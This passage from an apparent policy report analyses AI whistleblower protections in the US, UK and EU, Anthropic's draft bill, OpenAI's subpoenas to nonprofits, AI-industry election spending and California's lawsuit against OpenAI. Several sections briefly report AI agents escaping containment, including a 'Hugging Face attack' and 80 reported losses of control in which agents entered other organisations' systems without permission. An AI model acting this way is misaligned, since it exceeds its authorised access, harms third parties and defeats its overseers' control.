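Companies would have to spend money defending lawsuits, even those they win. The bill has no exemption for small businesses, and doubled back pay gives employees a reason to sue. The airline procedure lets the Labor Department order an employee who complains frivolously or in bad faith to pay the employer's legal fees, but only up to $1,000. But the department's investigation might settle many cases before they reach court. Frontier developers can afford the expense, so the cost is a better argument for exempting small firms than for rejecting the bill.

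### The FRONTIER Act and state laws

A whistleblower's report achieves more if the person who receives it can act. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, using nearly the same thresholds as SB 53. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and in an emergency the Secretary could issue it without warning the company. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. An official with this power could have stopped the engineer's test before Monday, but only if the official thought the escape might cause a catastrophe.

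The bill would also preempt, or override, some state laws. States could not impose their own catastrophic-risk requirements on AI developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. In return, state attorneys general could receive safety reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules.

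SB 53's ban on retaliation would probably survive, because an employee's warning is not a disclosure by the developer. But SB 53 also protects employees who report violations of its transparency rules, and that protection would mean little if the state could no longer enforce them. The FRONTIER Act would partly make up for this by creating federal rules, because Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code already protects employees who report violations of federal law.

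States would keep some power to halt development. Under the bill, federal officials could stop a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Secretary's orders, but this restriction does not apply to states. The bill also leaves general state laws in force, so California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies mainly on public nuisance and unfair competition law, could probably continue. The emergency shutdown power that Governor Newsom's expert panel recommended might also be possible, since a shutdown is not transparency, auditing or incident reporting. But a state could probably not require a company to pass an outside audit before restarting a model.

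The wider House package would go further and block, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Congress has resisted broad preemption before. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November 2026 and a vote on a combined bill in December.

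### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had privately given members of Congress its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that, under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The danger would have to be imminent, come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, and meet SB 53's threshold for casualties or damage.

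| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who could halt a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| State rules it would override | Transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | The same three subjects |
| State orders to halt a model | Not expressly forbidden | Apparently forbidden in some cases |
| Outside auditors | Need a federal licence | Need only register |
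| Whistleblowers | No section | Developers must protect them |

The entry on state orders relies on a reading by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. He wrote that one provision seemed intended to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model to prevent an imminent catastrophe. He added that the Commerce Department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. Calvin concluded that the draft would protect the public less than existing law does. His comments appear in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, a critical post by thezvi.

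Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote the earlier work on protecting AI whistleblowers, was milder. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. One reason to involve a judge, he said, is that a president could use an emergency power to punish a company he disliked. Anthropic has some grounds for this fear, since the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. But the same fear is a reason to let states keep their own powers, and the draft appears to take those powers away.

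Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the draft put proposals Anthropic had published in June into legal language, took its thresholds from California law, and did not include everything the company wanted. States would keep their whistleblower laws, child protection rules and ordinary liability law, he said, and courts would resolve ambiguities in the states' favour. He added that some members of Congress would not support a safety bill without preemption.

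He promised to revise the preemption section to make clear that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a company's capacity to shut down a model. That would not necessarily let a state order a shutdown. Anthropic would also reconsider the thresholds, work on stricter incident reporting, and look for ways to stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators. On the judge's role, Cimino agreed that the standard must not be so high that nobody could use the power, but he offered only to discuss it further.

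The critic mainly replied that an error with a frontier model may be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop the model first and argue in court afterwards. He also complained that the thresholds would have missed the Hugging Face attack. He is right about the power to halt a model, but Cimino said the draft would require companies to report any model that broke out of containment and reached outside systems, whatever the damage.

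Anthropic's earlier position makes the preemption harder to defend. In June it said Congress should override state law only with a federal system at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, argued that the draft did not meet this standard because it was weaker than the framework and, in places, weaker than existing state laws.

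## Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism, and the law in Britain and the EU

While Congress was considering a national law for AI whistleblowers, some researchers at Google DeepMind in London discovered that their contracts barred them from criticising Google for life. British law cancels part of that ban. Unlike most American law, it also protects workers who report a danger to health or safety even if nobody has broken a law.

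### How the clause came to light

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, spent three years at Google DeepMind and worked on electricity grids. She resigned over Google's work with the US and Israeli militaries, and her last day was October 20, 2026, according to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026). In a BBC interview the next day, she said that in principle she could not criticise Google "for the duration of my life".

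Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, had left earlier in October, also over military work. On the day of Liguori's interview, he posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and that it made no exception for protected disclosures. He says he raised the problem in a formal disclosure in September and nothing changed.

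Colleagues then checked their own contracts, and some found the same words. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984", after George Orwell's novel. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, which draws on reporting by The Washington Post, shows that Google responded differently for three groups:

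- **People who leave:** on October 30 an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against them.
- **New hires:** on November 3 a spokesperson said that Google had recently removed the part of the clause that applies after employment ends.
- **Existing staff:** their contracts have not changed, and Google did not say whether they would.

The promise to leavers helps, but Google made it in an internal message, and a later manager could try to withdraw it. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that staff therefore want Google to remove the clause from existing contracts too. New hires are still barred from criticising Google while they work there, but this matters less than it seems to, because British employees owe their employer a duty of loyalty even without such a clause.

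Google said it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and has dedicated channels for concerns and strict policies against retaliation (Paul, 2026, *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*). But Liguori told the BBC that people were "scared of retaliation". Neither she nor Kirsch says Google forced them out, and there is no public report of Google trying to enforce the clause against either of them. The clause also has no reported link to equity, unlike the exit terms OpenAI dropped in 2024.

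### Which statements section 43J frees

Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes a term in a worker's agreement void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. The rest of the term remains valid, so a worker who makes a protected disclosure in an interview can still breach the clause with other statements in the same interview.

To qualify for protection, a worker must disclose information, not just an opinion. They must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show that a listed type of wrongdoing has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The list includes crimes, breaches of a legal obligation, danger to someone's health or safety, damage to the environment, and deliberate concealment of any of these. These tests apply to what the worker said, whatever their reasons for resigning.

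Suppose a tester at Google DeepMind considers making three statements:

1. "Our unreleased model gave a novice working instructions for a nerve agent in 6 of 50 attempts." This is information about a danger to health and safety, so it probably qualifies.
2. "Google should not sell AI to the Pentagon." This is an opinion about company policy. It almost certainly doesn't qualify, so section 43J does not free her to say it.
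3. "The Pentagon is using our model to choose targets without proper human control." This might qualify if she has evidence. Google's agreement allows "any lawful government purpose" but restricts that use, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*, so she could be reporting a breach of contract as well as a danger to life. But the law does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, which could rule out classified evidence.

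Most of Liguori's public criticism resembles the second statement. HR NEWS reported in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* that she said the danger lay in "a specific human choice" to integrate AI into military systems without limits, and that worrying about rogue models lets leaders avoid responsibility for present decisions. Google rejects the premise that any customer's military is using its technology to harm civilians. Kirsch's criticism is harder to classify. He told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and had limited ability to see them. That is closer to information, but he would have to connect it to a particular danger or broken obligation.

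Warnings about future models face a different difficulty, because in *Kraus v Penna* an appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" in this part of the Act as more probable than not. A researcher who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5% could argue that she still meets this test, because the question under the Act is whether someone's safety is likely to be endangered, not whether anyone is likely to die, and a 5% chance of a catastrophe is already a danger. Tribunals have not had to apply this reasoning to a frontier model.

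Protection also depends on who receives the disclosure. A worker can report to the employer or, on stricter terms, to a "prescribed person", usually a regulator. They do not generally have to tell the employer first, as Legal 500's *What The Government's Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform Could Mean For Employers* (2026) notes. British law can also protect a disclosure to a journalist, which section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code does not. For that protection, the worker must believe the information is substantially true, act reasonably, and not act for personal gain. Usually they must also have reported the problem already, or have good reason to fear punishment or a cover-up. That last condition does not apply if the wrongdoing is exceptionally serious. The tester's first statement might meet this standard, but she would have to explain why she went to the BBC before a regulator.

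### How a void clause can still silence people

One Google employee doubted that the clause was enforceable and thought that, if it wasn't, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Google has not explained why it wanted a lifetime ban. Companies ordinarily want to stop former insiders from damaging their reputation, so Google may not have meant to intimidate anyone, but the clause may still intimidate staff.

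In an invented example, a former researcher wants to publish an essay about weak safety testing. Her lawyer thinks she would have a 90% chance of winning if Google sued. If she lost, she would owe £200,000, including Google's legal costs, because the losing side in an English court usually pays most of the winner's costs. A lawsuit would therefore cost her £20,000 on average and bring a year or two of worry, and she would earn nothing by winning. She might well stay silent, even though the clause would probably fail in court. Google's promise not to sue people who leave greatly reduces this risk, if she has heard of the promise and trusts it.

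She would also have to decide which of her sentences section 43J protects. A cautious lawyer would tell her to cut any that might not be protected, including the general criticism that explains why the test results matter. The section imposes no penalty for writing an overbroad clause, so a company loses little by including one.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 will cancel more of these clauses in Britain, but not the part that restricts warnings about AI. It will void terms that stop workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Make Work Pay* (2026). The government is still working out the exceptions and expects the regulations to take effect in 2027. A DeepMind engineer could then describe a manager's discrimination without having to show that the account was a protected disclosure, but would still have to show this when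 reporting a dangerous test result.

### The British consultation

On October 12, 2026, nine days before Liguori's interview, the British government opened a review of the whole whistleblowing framework. Pressure had been growing since July 2025, when ministers published a study of the framework by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton. A member of the House of Lords called the study "jaw-dropping" and said it left the government no choice but fundamental reform (Parallel Parliament's *Employment Rights Bill Debate* (2025)). The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026) is open for responses until January 8, 2027. The government has not committed to most of the changes below.

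| Subject | The law now | What the government is considering |
|---|---|---|
| Types of wrongdoing | No category for AI | Adding or clarifying AI risks to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure |
| Reports to a regulator | The worker must believe the information is "substantially true" | Dropping this requirement |
| Employers' procedures | Guidance only, outside some regulated industries | Better guidance, or a legal duty for private employers with 50 or more staff |
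| Emergency court orders after a dismissal | The employee must apply within 7 days | 14 days |
| Financial rewards | No Serious Fraud Office scheme | Payments for information about economic crime |

An AI category would add little for someone warning about a pathogen, because the law already covers dangers to health. It could help a security engineer who finds that a foreign government could easily steal a model's weights. There may be no physical danger yet, and the company may not have broken any law, but the theft could harm national security. Stephenson Harwood's *The UK Government's New Consultation On Whistleblowing* (2026) notes that the government specifically mentions increasingly capable frontier models.

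The "substantially true" test matters most to people who see only part of the evidence. An engineer in London might hear from a colleague that a team in California skipped a test. She may reasonably believe that this points to a danger, but without the records she may not be confident that it is true. She can tell her manager now, but telling a regulator would be riskier. Howard Kennedy's *Whistleblowing* (2026) says that the extra requirement may deter people from reporting to outsiders, but that dropping it could bring regulators more speculative allegations. In AI the case for dropping it looks stronger, because companies control nearly all the evidence and a regulator can ask for records that the engineer can't get.

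She would also have trouble finding the right regulator. Britain has more than 90 prescribed persons, listed by sector, but no regulator for frontier AI. Members of Parliament are on the list, but the AI Security Institute does not appear to be. The government doubts that a central whistleblowing office is necessary and suggests an AI tool to direct people to the right body, according to Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026). Such a tool would not solve the lack of a frontier AI regulator. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed weak whistleblower protection as one of the ten gaps it identified. It heard from former employees about contracts and financial pressures that discourage people from raising concerns, and it recommended a new regulator with the power to pause training and block releases (Society for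 Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*).

A duty to have procedures would change less at Google, which already has reporting channels, than at a small start-up, which the 50-employee threshold might exempt anyway. The proposed duty to follow up on concerns is more useful. Littler Mendelson's *UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform* (2026) explains that employers would have to take reasonable steps to assess whether a concern had merit, but would not have to investigate every concern formally. Under this duty, Google would have had to assess Kirsch's September complaint if it counted as a whistleblowing disclosure. Google may have assessed it anyway and disagreed with it.

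The rewards would be for significant, original information that leads to successful action against a company. They would cover only economic crime, so, like the American awards, they would pay nothing for a warning about danger alone. People anywhere in the world could apply, including staff in San Francisco.

### The European Union's Whistleblower Directive

Since Britain left the EU, its workers have not had the benefit of the EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019. The directive covers employees, former employees, contractors and job applicants, among others. It sets rules for three ways of reporting:

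1. **Inside the company.** Employers with at least 50 workers must have a channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive encourages people to start here but doesn't require it.
2. **To an authority.** A worker can go directly to a national authority or the relevant EU body.
3. **To the public.** The directive protects a worker who has already reported to an authority and seen no appropriate action, usually within three months. It also protects someone who goes public at once because of an imminent or obvious danger to the public, such as a risk of irreversible damage, or because an authority would probably punish them or do nothing.

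A researcher who learns on Monday that her company will publish a dangerous model's weights on Friday could plausibly use the exception for irreversible damage.

The directive also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once a worker shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the law presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had justified grounds. In California, by contrast, the worker must first show that her report contributed to the harm. Britain is stricter still in dismissal cases, because the disclosure must be the only or main reason. If a manager dismissed a tester mostly for missed deadlines and partly for her warnings, the tester would probably lose a British claim for unfair dismissal but might win in California. The company would be in the weakest position in an EU country, since the directive's preamble says the employer should show that its action was not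 linked to the report in any way.

No contract can waive these rights, so a clause like Google's could not block a protected report. A company also cannot successfully sue a worker for revealing a trade secret if she had reasonable grounds to think she needed to reveal it. The US immunity for revealing trade secrets covers a narrower set of recipients.

### How the AI Act changes what workers can report

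The directive protects reports of breaches of EU law in listed areas, but not reports of dangers that involve no such breach. This leaves a smaller gap than in the US, because the EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their most capable general-purpose models, protect those models against theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. A tester who finds that managers are ignoring a serious danger can therefore often describe it as a breach.

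The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025. For models already on the market by that date, companies have until August 2027 to comply. The Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the Act since August 2, 2026, when the European Commission also gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Amendments made in 2026 postponed most duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models or the protection of whistleblowers. So an employee can now report that a frontier developer skipped a required risk assessment, but a report that recruitment software lacks the paperwork for high-risk systems would not yet describe a breach.

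The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Employees can write in any official EU language, stay anonymous and exchange messages with the office through an encrypted inbox. For the first eight months, people who used the tool to report a breach of the AI Act were protected from retaliation under the directive only if their report also concerned an area the directive already covered, such as consumer protection. The directive now covers reports of AI Act breaches, and anonymous reporters whom the company later identifies can also claim its protection.

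The Act does not apply to AI systems supplied exclusively for military purposes, so it would have given little support to Liguori's main objection even if she had worked in Paris.

### American employers and models built abroad

British protection depends mainly on where someone works. A minister's written answer, *Public Sector* (Dearden, 2026), confirmed that it covers workers in Great Britain. A contract that chooses Californian law doesn't take it away, and the 1996 Act applies whether the wrongdoing happens in Britain or abroad. An engineer in OpenAI's London office could therefore report a danger in a model that colleagues are training in Texas. If the company dismissed her for it, a tribunal could award compensation without the usual cap, which matters to someone with a lot of unvested equity.

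But the tribunal could only compensate her. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that most of the leading models come from companies based in the US and China, beyond British jurisdiction. Britain could perhaps keep such a model off the British market if Parliament created the power, but it could not stop the company from training it.

The EU can put more pressure on a foreign developer, because the AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it built the model. The Commission can demand information and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It has less influence over a model that a company uses only internally, and the company can run a dangerous test long before it decides where to sell the model.

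An employee in Dublin would rely on Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act, which implements the directive and which Stephenson Harwood describes as one model for the British reforms. Her colleague in San Francisco could send the same evidence through the AI Office's tool, and the directive has no nationality requirement. But if the company dismissed him in California, he would probably have to sue there, and neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 clearly protects a report to a European regulator. If the evidence also showed a breach of American law or a catastrophic risk, he would be safer sending it to California's attorney general as well.

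## Pressure on critics, legislators and investigators outside the companies

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who work for a company. OpenAI cannot fire a campaigner who criticises it, a legislator who tries to regulate it or a prosecutor who investigates it. But a company or its executives can make a critic's work expensive, spend money to defeat a legislator, or keep evidence from a prosecutor.

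They also have a right to do some of this. A company may defend itself in court, rich people may spend money on elections, and anyone who receives a subpoena (a legal demand for documents or testimony) may object to it. Four questions help to separate self-defence and political speech from punishment:

- Does the action burden its target much more than the stated purpose requires?
- Are the company's demands or arguments relevant to that purpose?
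- Does the timing fit the stated purpose, or does it fit something the critic was about to do?
- Can the target afford to respond, and will others with as little money keep quiet after watching?

### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

On August 19, 2025, a man came to Tyler Johnston's door with subpoenas from OpenAI. Johnston is the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. One 15-page subpoena was for the nonprofit and another was for Johnston personally. The Midas Project had helped publish *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on the company's history, and had collected more than 10,000 signatures on a letter asking OpenAI to be open about its restructuring.

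At least seven nonprofits received such subpoenas, according to Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. OpenAI sent them as part of its defence against Elon Musk, who was suing to stop the restructuring. Some of the demands had much more to do with that lawsuit than others:

| What OpenAI demanded | From whom | Connection to Musk's lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Any funding from Musk or involvement with him | Many of the recipients | Clear, if Musk was directing OpenAI's critics |
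| Every donor, with dates and amounts | The Midas Project and others | Weak, since an answer about Musk would have been enough |
| All documents about OpenAI's structure and possible changes to it | The Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation and others | Partial: the lawsuit was about the restructuring, but a critic's files prove little about it |
| All communications about SB 53 or its "potential impact on OpenAI" | Encode | None apparent |
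| All communications about SB 1047 and AB 501 | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | None apparent for SB 1047, but AB 501 might have blocked the restructuring |

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said publicly that the company subpoenaed Encode to learn about any conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, because Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case opposing the restructuring. He said the other nonprofits had also seemed to oppose it, so Musk could in theory be backing them. According to The Decoder, Kwon also said that companies routinely use sheriffs to deliver subpoenas. He said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had offered comments on how to fit it with other standards.

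OpenAI had some grounds for suspicion. Musk had offered $97.4 billion for the company that year, and a court filing showed that he had approached Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, about financing the bid (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg*). Earlier in August, the judge had allowed OpenAI to pursue claims against Musk over his press statements, social media posts and legal actions (Malay Mail, 2025). If Musk had secretly paid a nonprofit to attack OpenAI, that might have been useful evidence.

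OpenAI could have asked each nonprofit only for a sworn answer about any relationship with Musk. Johnston said he wouldn't have minded that question. The San Francisco Foundation said it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, found it "really hard" to see how the nonprofits' funding was relevant, given how speculative the links were.

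The timing of OpenAI's subpoenas is consistent with both intimidation and ordinary litigation. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received his before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which Encode had worked on. In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, he wrote that he kept quiet about it until the signing to avoid distracting from the bill. He believes OpenAI used Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics. But The Midas Project's subpoena came within weeks of the ruling that let OpenAI's claims against Musk proceed, when a company would normally start gathering evidence for them.

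The court became uneasy about the breadth of OpenAI's requests. In August, a judge who had allowed the company to seek evidence about Musk's bid wrote that the court was reconsidering, given how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". OpenAI's lawyers replied that their requests about the bid were targeted. By the end of the month, a magistrate judge had blocked further demands about the bid and Meta's part in it, ruling that they had to wait (Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). Neither that ruling nor any other public ruling settles whether the nonprofits had to comply with their subpoenas. The Future of Life Institute, whose president had received a subpoena in August, received one of its own on October 2.

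The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. A hypothetical $20,000 bill for fighting a subpoena would use up more than a quarter of that. Johnston avoided handing over everything OpenAI wanted, at least at first, but when he tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer refused, with at least one citing the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Encode, which had three staff, found lawyers who worked for free. Calvin said this saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

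*The OpenAI Files* drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, so if the nonprofit had complied in full, its records could also have shown the company which of them had talked. Those who had signed OpenAI's confidentiality agreements would have had good reason to worry about that.

Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, criticised the subpoenas in a post on X, saying he did so "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career". He argued that OpenAI had a duty to all of humanity and should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", and that insiders sometimes have to speak up when power goes wrong. In 2024 he had opposed letting safety staff reveal company secrets when they judged it right. His post was consistent with that position because it criticised a public action and revealed nothing confidential. OpenAI disbanded his team a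 few months later, but no public evidence connects that decision to his post.

The question about Musk's money was legitimate self-defence. The demand for Encode's messages about SB 53 is much harder to justify, because it was irrelevant to the stated purpose and burdened a small group that had lobbied for a law OpenAI disliked. Lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get, so an overbroad demand doesn't prove that anyone meant to punish Encode. But Kwon defended the subpoenas after Calvin publicised that demand, so OpenAI's leadership cannot blame it entirely on overzealous lawyers.

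These groups kept speaking out after the subpoenas. In February 2026, the watchdog The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, and that autumn Calvin publicly criticised Anthropic's draft bill. Smaller groups may have decided not to start, but there is no way to count them.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

When Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026, a political network called Leading the Future promised to spend millions to stop him.

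Leading the Future began in August 2025. It is built around super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. It has one arm for Democratic races, Think Big, and another for Republican ones. A related nonprofit can run advertisements about issues without naming its donors. By its own count the network raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, lists the largest known donors:

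- Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna, who together gave $25 million
- Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a large investment firm, who each contributed $12.5 million in 2025
- other technology investors, including Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway

The Brockmans gave their own money, and OpenAI itself is not among the reported donors.

Think Big spent over $8 million against Bores, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Its side was outspent. Public First, a network that favours stricter rules for AI, spent $15 million to support him, and smaller groups added more. Anthropic, a frontier developer, had given about half of the $80 million that Public First's main organisation had raised. The president of another frontier developer helped fund the campaign against Bores.

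Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23, with 35% to Micah Lasher's 39% when most votes had been counted. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* pointed out that the result is weak evidence of what the AI money did. Lasher was the favourite from the start. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, endorsed him, and so did Governor Kathy Hochul, who had signed Bores's bill into law. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put at least $10 million behind Lasher's campaign, more than Think Big spent. The attacks may have helped Bores by making him better known. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

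The network targeted Bores because of his views on AI regulation. If retaliation means harming someone for objecting to what companies do, the campaign arguably qualifies. But nobody is entitled to win an election, and voters need to hear opponents criticise politicians' records to choose between candidates. Since *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court has treated independent spending of this kind as protected speech, even in very large amounts. Leading the Future says it wants a single national framework with protections for children and communities, which is a normal political goal.

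The network's advertisements do less well on relevance. They attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company, and for taking donations from its employees. Lonsdale, one of the network's donors, co-founded Palantir (NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*). Some voters care about a candidate's ties to Palantir, so the advertisements could be fair comment, but they did little to explain why the donors wanted Bores to lose.

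Bores made the stronger complaint, according to Newsday, when he warned that the spending would deter other state lawmakers and members of Congress. Transformer compared the campaign with that of Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, which warned other politicians by spending more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. This is a cheap way to exert influence. Eight million dollars is enough for only one big race, but about 7,400 state legislators can read about it, and few of them could expect $15 million from the other side. If a legislator quietly drops an AI bill as a result, there is no record of the reason.

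Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which had published *The OpenAI Files* with The Midas Project, said Leading the Future had tried to "intimidate" lawmakers into not taking risks on AI safety. The same objection could apply to the pro-safety side. Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of AI, spent over $1 million against each of two candidates in November, and both lost. The campaign against Bores may be easier to call punishment because he had written a law regulating companies linked to the donors, which gave the donors a direct financial interest in making an example of him. But Anthropic also has a financial interest in which rules Congress adopts.

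### The November 2026 elections

If the aim was to frighten legislators, the November results probably weakened the threat. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the two networks' totals:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the election cycle | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
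| Winners | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |

Leading the Future's success rate was higher, 85% against 59%, but it had backed many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The group spent more than $4.1 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, which Donald Trump had carried by 18 points. Public First's winners included two legislators who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. Sherrod Brown also won back a Senate seat, partly by appealing to voters' unease about data centres.

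Both networks had mostly withdrawn by then. An analysis by The Intercept, which HR NEWS summarised, found that the networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections. Greg Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation in September. By election day two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, so open support from the industry had become a liability for some candidates. Democrats did well across the country for many other reasons, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) quoted Bores as saying that an alliance with the worst parts of the industry was now "kryptonite for a campaign".

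A state legislator would still be unwise to ignore the threat. Money has more influence in a primary, where fewer people vote and they can't choose by party. Leading the Future had set out to defeat only one candidate by then, and that candidate lost.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

An attorney general has much more power than a nonprofit and, unlike Bores, can compel a company to answer. But when Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, one of his allegations was that the company had thwarted his investigation of the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents.

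Bonta's lawsuit makes two claims. The first is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers a community or a large number of people. The state argues that the danger unsafe tests pose to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs their value to society, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

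Bonta wants the court to order safer practices and make OpenAI give up any profits it gained from the alleged misconduct. He also wants the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, to each pay $2,500 per violation. Together they would owe $400,000, a trivial sum for them, if the court counted each of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported as one violation, but $5 billion if it instead counted each misled customer and there were a million of them. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either penalty.

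The nuisance claim is probably the harder one, because much of it concerns harm that hasn't happened yet. The Hugging Face attack mainly affected one company. Bonta also points to breaches of code databases, public websites and Australian government health data, and argues that future escapes could threaten almost anything connected to the internet. OpenAI could reply that most of the 80 incidents were nothing like the attack on Hugging Face. No court has ruled on either claim.

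The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). He said the steps OpenAI had taken included detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

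Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can publish a lot about an incident without answering an investigator's specific questions. It chooses what to put in its own reports, and OpenAI also chose the dates that METR's team could examine. But Bonta sued less than seven weeks after the subpoena he announced at the end of September, and a large company can easily need longer than that to search its records and remove privileged material. A list of the 80 incidents should have been quicker to produce, since OpenAI had already counted them.

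OpenAI had the same right as Johnston to object to demands it thought too broad. Slow or incomplete answers are not retaliation, because they do Bonta no personal harm. But they can still defeat oversight, because OpenAI holds nearly all the evidence about what its agents did, whereas Johnston's files mattered little to Musk's lawsuit. Under California law, Bonta could have asked a court to enforce the subpoenas, and a judge could then have decided whether the company's objections were valid. No such ruling is public, and neither of the lawsuit's two claims is for obstruction itself.

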